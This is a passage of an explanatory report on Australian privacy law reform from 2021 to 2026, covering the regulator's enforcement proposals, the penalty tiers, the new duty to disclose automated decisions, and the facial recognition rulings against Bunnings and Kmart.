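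With a single penalty, a small clinic's careless mistake would carry the same theoretical maximum as a multinational's deliberate misuse of data. The OAIC responded to this concern by saying that its published enforcement policy would guide its choices, and that it was unlikely to seek penalties for minor or inadvertent breaches by organisations that cooperated. It was also open to having similar factors written into the law. This is a reasonable answer because a court would still set the amount, but small organisations would have to put a good deal of trust in the regulator's judgement. The UNSW Allens Hub (2023) later also saw benefits in a single penalty over tiers, and suggested lower penalties for organisations that had taken active steps to reduce foreseeable risks.

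If the government kept the tiers, the OAIC's fallback was to drop "repeated" as a separate test, because repeated breaches already fall within the ordinary meaning of "serious", and to put guidance on "serious" in the Act. Under that guidance, a breach could be serious if it affects many people slightly, or if it raises the risk of harm to a large group before anyone can prove actual harm. This matters for automated systems, which can repeat one small error across a million files. A company's record with the regulator would count too. The OAIC also warned that the middle penalty had to be high enough to deter moderate and even large breaches.

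### Fines without a court case

Court cases are slow and expensive, so the OAIC also asked for the power to issue infringement notices. In the OAIC's *Privacy regulator welcomes proposals to strengthen privacy protections*, Falk called these notices "a quick and cost-effective way to deter non-compliant behaviour". In *Regulation and enforcement*, the law firm Allens noted that many had long seen the lack of this power as an important omission from the 2014 enforcement regime.

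The Discussion Paper would have limited the notices to the lowest tier of breaches. The OAIC wanted them for any interference with privacy, with amounts varying by type of organisation. The office would issue a notice only after an investigation, and would have to go to court if the recipient refused to pay. It expected to use the power mainly for low- and medium-level cases where the facts and the law were relatively clear.

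An infringement notice would suit a missing explanation in a privacy policy, but not a dispute over whether an insurer's profiling is fair and reasonable, because the parties could argue over every factor in the test.

The UNSW Allens Hub feared that the OAIC would use the notices too often. The office had long been more a conciliator than an enforcer and had suffered from "chronic under-resourcing", so it might settle for small fines when the public interest required a court case. The researchers compared this with the financial regulator's over-reliance on negotiated undertakings, which a royal commission had criticised. The OAIC itself asked for adequate funding for court action and supported levies on industry to help pay for its work.

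### Evidence and complaints

The commissioner could enter premises and inspect documents with a warrant, but the Act did not expressly allow copying the documents or operating a computer to find them. The OAIC asked for both powers, and for warrants to preserve evidence that someone might destroy. It also wanted to fine people who failed to hand over information when the Act required it. In one complaint about access to health information, an organisation refused to give the OAIC the information even after a formal notice. A power only to inspect documents is inadequate for investigating automated decisions, because most of the evidence is likely to be on a computer.

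The OAIC also wanted an express power to order organisations to delete information they had collected unlawfully. Without this power, an organisation might retain the information and keep benefiting from it. The proposal did not mention AI models already trained on such information, so a company might have been able to delete the data but keep the model.

Using these powers would require staff, and complaints took up much of the office's time. Under section 40(1), the commissioner "shall investigate" complaints, so the OAIC had to look into each one at least far enough to find a ground for stopping. Recommendation 48 would have changed "shall" to "may". The OAIC could then have weighed the resources an investigation would take against the likely remedy, and put more effort into problems that affect many people.

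Someone with a small but genuine grievance may get no investigation. In response, the OAIC in 2021 supported a direct right of action, which would let people sue an APP entity that had interfered with their privacy. There would be no seriousness threshold and no cap on damages. People would first have to complain to the OAIC or an ombudsman, to have the case assessed for conciliation, and then get the court's permission to sue. The UNSW Allens Hub called these two steps a "double barrier". It wanted a cheap, fast procedure, and a right for non-profit groups to bring cases on people's behalf, as the GDPR allows.

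The OAIC also supported a separate right to sue, a statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy. It would apply to people and organisations that the Privacy Act doesn't cover, such as a neighbour who films someone over the back fence. But it would cover only serious intrusions into private life and serious misuse of private information, so someone refused a loan because of a faulty score would probably find the direct right of action more useful.

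## From the submissions to the law, 2022 to 2026

In September and October 2022, hackers stole the records of millions of customers from the telecommunications company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. In November, before the review had finished, Parliament passed the Privacy Legislation Amendment (Enforcement and Other Measures) Act 2022, which raised the maximum fine for serious or repeated breaches from $2.22 million to $50 million or more, as the technology news site InnovationAus reported. The commissioner also gained the power to demand information about data breaches, with fines of up to $93,900 for refusing.

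The new maximum penalty for a company is the greatest of $50 million, three times the benefit it obtained from the breach, or 30% of its adjusted turnover over the relevant period, according to the marketing industry body ADMA. The turnover figure applies only if a court cannot work out the benefit. In 2021 the OAIC had accepted a much lower maximum but wanted it to apply to any interference with privacy. The 2022 Act raised the maximum but kept the "serious or repeated" threshold.

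### What the review proposed and what the government accepted

The Attorney-General's Department published its final report, with 116 proposals, on 16 February 2023. The government responded on 28 September 2023, agreeing to 38 proposals, agreeing in principle to 68 and noting 10. Agreement in principle meant the government would consult the affected organisations and assess the impact before deciding, which is close to what Ai Group had asked for.

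| Subject | 2023 report | Government response | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and reasonable test | Adopt it, even where a person has consented | Agreed in principle | Not included |
| Facial recognition and other biometrics | Consider stricter risk assessments | Agreed in principle | Not included |
| Automated decisions in privacy policies | Require disclosure | Agreed | Included, from 10 December 2026 |
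| Right to request an explanation of an automated decision | Create one | Agreed | Not included |
| Penalties | Add two lower tiers and drop "repeated" | Agreed | Included |

The report came close to what the OAIC wanted on fairness, but it did not propose the ban the OAIC had sought on commercial one-to-many biometric matching. It went further than the OAIC had in 2021 on automated decisions, recommending a right to ask for meaningful information about how a substantially automated decision was made. The OAIC later explained that people need such information to use their other rights, for example under discrimination law.

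These similarities do not show that the OAIC's submissions changed the outcome. CHOICE and the Australian Privacy Foundation had also supported a fairness test, and the department itself had proposed the privacy policy disclosure and the tiered penalties in its 2021 Discussion Paper. The report kept the department's penalty structure despite the OAIC's objection.

### The first instalment of reform

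The *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* became law on 10 December 2024. Lawyers call it the first tranche because it left for later most of the proposals that the government had accepted only in principle. It did not remove the small business exemption or widen the definition of personal information, two changes the OAIC had wanted in 2020.

The OAIC got some of its smaller requests. The Privacy Act's objects now recognise the public interest in protecting privacy, and the minister can direct the commissioner to write a binding code on a particular subject or for a particular class of organisations. The OAIC had wanted codes for the restricted practices it proposed, but the 2024 Act has no list of such practices.

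People have also had the right to sue for serious invasions of privacy since 10 June 2025. Claimants started two cases soon afterwards, according to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers. Parliament has not enacted the broader direct right of action that the OAIC also supported.

### Which automated decisions the new duty covers

The duty to disclose automated decisions sits in three new clauses of APP 1, numbered 1.7 to 1.9. It applies if an organisation meets three conditions, which the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out:

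- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

"Computer program" has its ordinary meaning, so it can cover a spreadsheet formula as well as a machine-learning model. This avoids the disputes over what counts as AI that would have arisen under the OAIC's preferred term, "AI-informed".

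A program's contribution to a person's decision is "substantial" if it is a key factor in the decision, and "direct" if it has a direct connection with making the decision. The OAIC considers that a spreadsheet meets both tests if staff on a domestic violence hotline use it to score callers and the score is a key factor in whom they help first. A formula that only turns a caller's date of birth into an age may be directly but not substantially related to the decision.

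Significant effects can be good or bad. They include granting or refusing a statutory benefit, changing someone's rights under a contract, and affecting access to an important service. Refusing or failing to make a decision also counts as a decision. A decision may be significant for a child or a person in difficulty but trivial for somebody else.

The organisation that arranged for the program owes the duty, even if another company built or runs it. An employer that buys a system to rank job applicants must therefore find out what the system does.

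If the three conditions are met, the privacy policy must state:

- the kinds of personal information the programs use
- the kinds of decisions the programs make on their own
- the kinds of decisions to which the programs contribute substantially and directly.

The Act sets the start date of 10 December 2026, and HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* confirmed it shortly beforehand. Organisations cannot exempt existing systems. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty covers any relevant decision made after that date, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

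### A loan application under the new rule

The loan applicant in the earlier example scored 55, just below the pass mark, after the lender wrongly recorded a missed payment. In this version, a clerk sees the score and signs the rejection.

The duty applies because the score was a key factor in the clerk's decision, the program used the applicant's personal information, and the OAIC regards restricting access to financial products as clearly significant. Without the clerk, the lender would still have to disclose the program. The only difference would be that it would have to include loan rejections among the decisions that a program makes on its own.

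The Act thus largely closes the gap that the OAIC saw in the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. But the benefit to the applicant is modest, because the lender could probably comply by stating in its privacy policy that a program uses repayment history, income and employment details to score loan applications, and that staff rely on the score when deciding them.

| What the applicant would learn | OAIC's 2021 proposal | The Act |
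|---|---|---|
| That a program helps to decide loan applications | Yes, in the policy and a collection notice | Yes, in the policy |
| What kinds of information it uses | Yes | Yes |
| How much each kind counts | Probably | No |
| Their own score | No | No |
| That the lender recorded a missed payment by mistake | No | No |

The loss of the collection notice probably matters most in practice, but the weights would also help. An applicant who knew that repayment history counted for half the score would have good reason to check that record first. Under either version, the applicant would still need to make a separate access request to find the mistake.

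The lender can also keep commercially confidential details of its system out of the policy, which settles the OAIC's difficulty over trade secrets in companies' favour, at least for now.

### The OAIC's guidance and the response from industry

The OAIC published its issues paper on 18 May 2026 and asked how it should interpret the duty. It had reason to doubt that organisations would disclose much unprompted. In October 2025 it had reviewed what 23 government agencies published under freedom of information law. All 23 had legal authority to use automated decision-making, but only 17% disclosed that they used it. Another 9% appeared to use it without disclosing it, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% used it.

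In one of the paper's fictional cases, staff at an aged-care agency use a chatbot to summarise applicants' files and recommend who is eligible, but a person always makes the final decision. In another, an online bookshop charges a customer from a wealthy postcode $100 for a book that costs a country customer $35. The OAIC asked whether the chatbot's role was substantial enough, and how large a price difference had to be to be significant.

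The Digital Economy Council of Australia (DECA), which represents blockchain, digital asset and AI businesses, argued in its *Submission to OAIC* (2026) that the duty should apply whenever a program's output is a material input to a decision, including when the program summarises a file or narrows the options. The duty would therefore cover the aged-care chatbot. DECA also argued that human review should not exempt a system if staff routinely accept its recommendations, and that the OAIC should look at how often staff overrule it.

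This reading is more demanding than the narrow one the Governance Institute wanted. Wide coverage is a surprising request from an industry group, though DECA also wanted to keep the burden down. It proposed a short statement in the privacy policy with a link to a fuller notice or register, and it opposed blanket high-risk categories that might hold back start-ups. It also promoted blockchain records, which some of its members would presumably want to sell, as a way to prove that a person had reviewed a decision.

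The OAIC released its guidance on 30 September 2026, about ten weeks before the duty began (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026). According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers, the factors in the guidance are how much staff rely on a program's output, whether they can override it, and how closely it is built into their work. An employer may therefore have to disclose decisions about bonuses that an AI tool recommends and a manager approves. The duty generally does not cover using AI to draft an email. It can cover charging people different prices if the goods or services are significant, which probably excludes most books.

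### Three tiers of penalties

The 2024 Act did not adopt the OAIC's first choice, a single penalty for any interference with privacy. It has three tiers:

| Section | What it covers | Maximum penalty stated in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 13G | Serious interference with privacy | For companies, the 2022 maximum of $50 million or more |
| 13H | Any interference with privacy | 2,000 penalty units |
| 13K | Listed breaches, such as a defective privacy policy | 200 penalty units |

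The government adjusts the value of a penalty unit for inflation. The OAIC has given the section 13H maximum as $660,000, or $330 a unit. Courts can generally order a company to pay up to five times the stated maximum, which at that rate is $3.3 million under section 13H and $330,000 under section 13K. LSJ's *The countdown is on for automated decision making transparency requirements* also gives $330,000 as the maximum for a defective privacy policy.

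The result is much closer to the OAIC's fallback. Section 13G no longer has a separate test for "repeated" breaches. Repetition is instead one of the factors a court may consider in deciding whether a breach is serious. Other factors include the number of people affected, the sensitivity of the information, and the actual and potential consequences. A court can therefore treat a widespread error as serious before anyone proves it caused harm. The list omits the company's record with the regulator, which the OAIC had also wanted considered, but a court may take any other relevant matter into account.

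If the OAIC sues under section 13G and cannot prove that the breach was serious, the court can still impose the middle penalty. This does much to solve the problem of companies whose poor records hide the harm they caused. The Act does less to address the OAIC's warning that the middle penalty must be high enough to deter large breaches. A fine of $3.3 million would hurt a medium-sized firm, but a major bank could pay it easily unless the court found many separate contraventions.

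### The first fines without a court case

The OAIC wanted to issue infringement notices for any interference with privacy. The Act allows them mainly for the breaches listed in section 13K, as the department had proposed. These are mostly failures that are easy to check, such as having no privacy policy, leaving required information out of it, or giving people no simple way to opt out of direct marketing. Unfair collection and failure to give a collection notice are not on the list, although regulations can add further principles.

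A listed company pays 200 penalty units for each alleged contravention, or $66,000 at $330 a unit. The OAIC can also issue a compliance notice, which orders an organisation to fix a breach or prevent a repeat. The recipient can ask a court to review the notice, but ignoring it can lead to another penalty.

The OAIC took almost two years to use these powers. In January 2026 it began checking the privacy policies of about 60 businesses that collect information in person. The National Law Review listed the sectors as property rental, pharmacies, licensed venues, car rental, car dealerships, and pawnbrokers and second-hand dealers. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices. Crotty (2026) reported in *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* that common faults included poor explanations of how businesses collect information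 in person.

So far there is little sign of the overuse of small fines that the UNSW Allens Hub feared. The check of privacy policies is useful practice for enforcing the duty on automated decisions, since the OAIC can look for a missing statement in the same way. But it is much harder to discover from outside that a business uses a program it has not mentioned.

### The reforms still waiting

The fair and reasonable test was still not law in early December 2026, although the government's draft bill includes it. Until Parliament passes such a bill, a company can rely on consent to justify a practice that would fail the test.

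The right to request an explanation has also stalled, even though the government agreed to it outright in 2023. The OAIC raised it again in a later consultation on government agencies' use of automated decisions, recommending that agencies explain their systems on request, in enough detail for people to use their rights of review. It also asked the government to consider public registers of the systems. The department was still working on the subject in May 2026. The recommendation covers only government agencies, so accepting it would not help a rejected loan applicant.

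Western Australia has already gone further. Since 1 July 2026, organisations covered by its new privacy law have had to notify people when they use automation to make significant decisions about them, explain on request how it works, and let people ask for human intervention. The OAIC calls the federal duty "less onerous".

### Facial recognition in shops without a ban

Two retail cases show how the existing law works without the ban the OAIC proposed. The hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021, comparing shoppers' faces with a list of people it considered a risk. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that this breached the Privacy Act. Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace a regulator's decision with its own.

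In early 2026 the tribunal accepted that Bunnings could collect facial images without consent in order to deal with serious crime in its stores, but it upheld findings that the company had not properly informed its customers.

Dino (2026) reported in *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces* that the OAIC then revised its guidance to reflect the ruling. Under the revised guidance, a prominent sign will not normally be enough to obtain shoppers' consent. A shop that relies on an exception must show that facial recognition is reasonably necessary and proportionate, after considering alternatives such as ordinary cameras, security guards and staff training. It must also tell customers specifically that it is collecting biometric information, and deal with inaccuracy and bias. A chain should assess its stores individually if their risks differ.

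Many of these considerations resemble the OAIC's proposed fairness factors, so the existing law can serve some of the same purposes. The main difference is that the ban proposed in 2021 would have stopped Bunnings from switching on the system unless it fitted a narrow exception in regulations. Under the existing law, Bunnings made its own judgement in 2018, and the tribunal ruled about eight years later. That delay supports the OAIC's argument for stopping such collection beforehand. But the ruling suggests that at least some shops have a strong claim to an exception, so much of the argument under a ban might have been about the wording of the regulations.

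In the OAIC's 2026 survey, 45% of Australians named facial recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks they face, up from 27% in 2023.

The next test case involves the retailer Kmart, which used facial recognition to detect refund fraud. Kind ruled against the company in August 2025. Like Bunnings, Kmart went to the tribunal, which has scheduled hearings for early 2027. Refund fraud generally poses less danger to staff and customers than the violence and threats that Bunnings cited, so the case may show how serious a problem must be before a shop can scan faces without consent.
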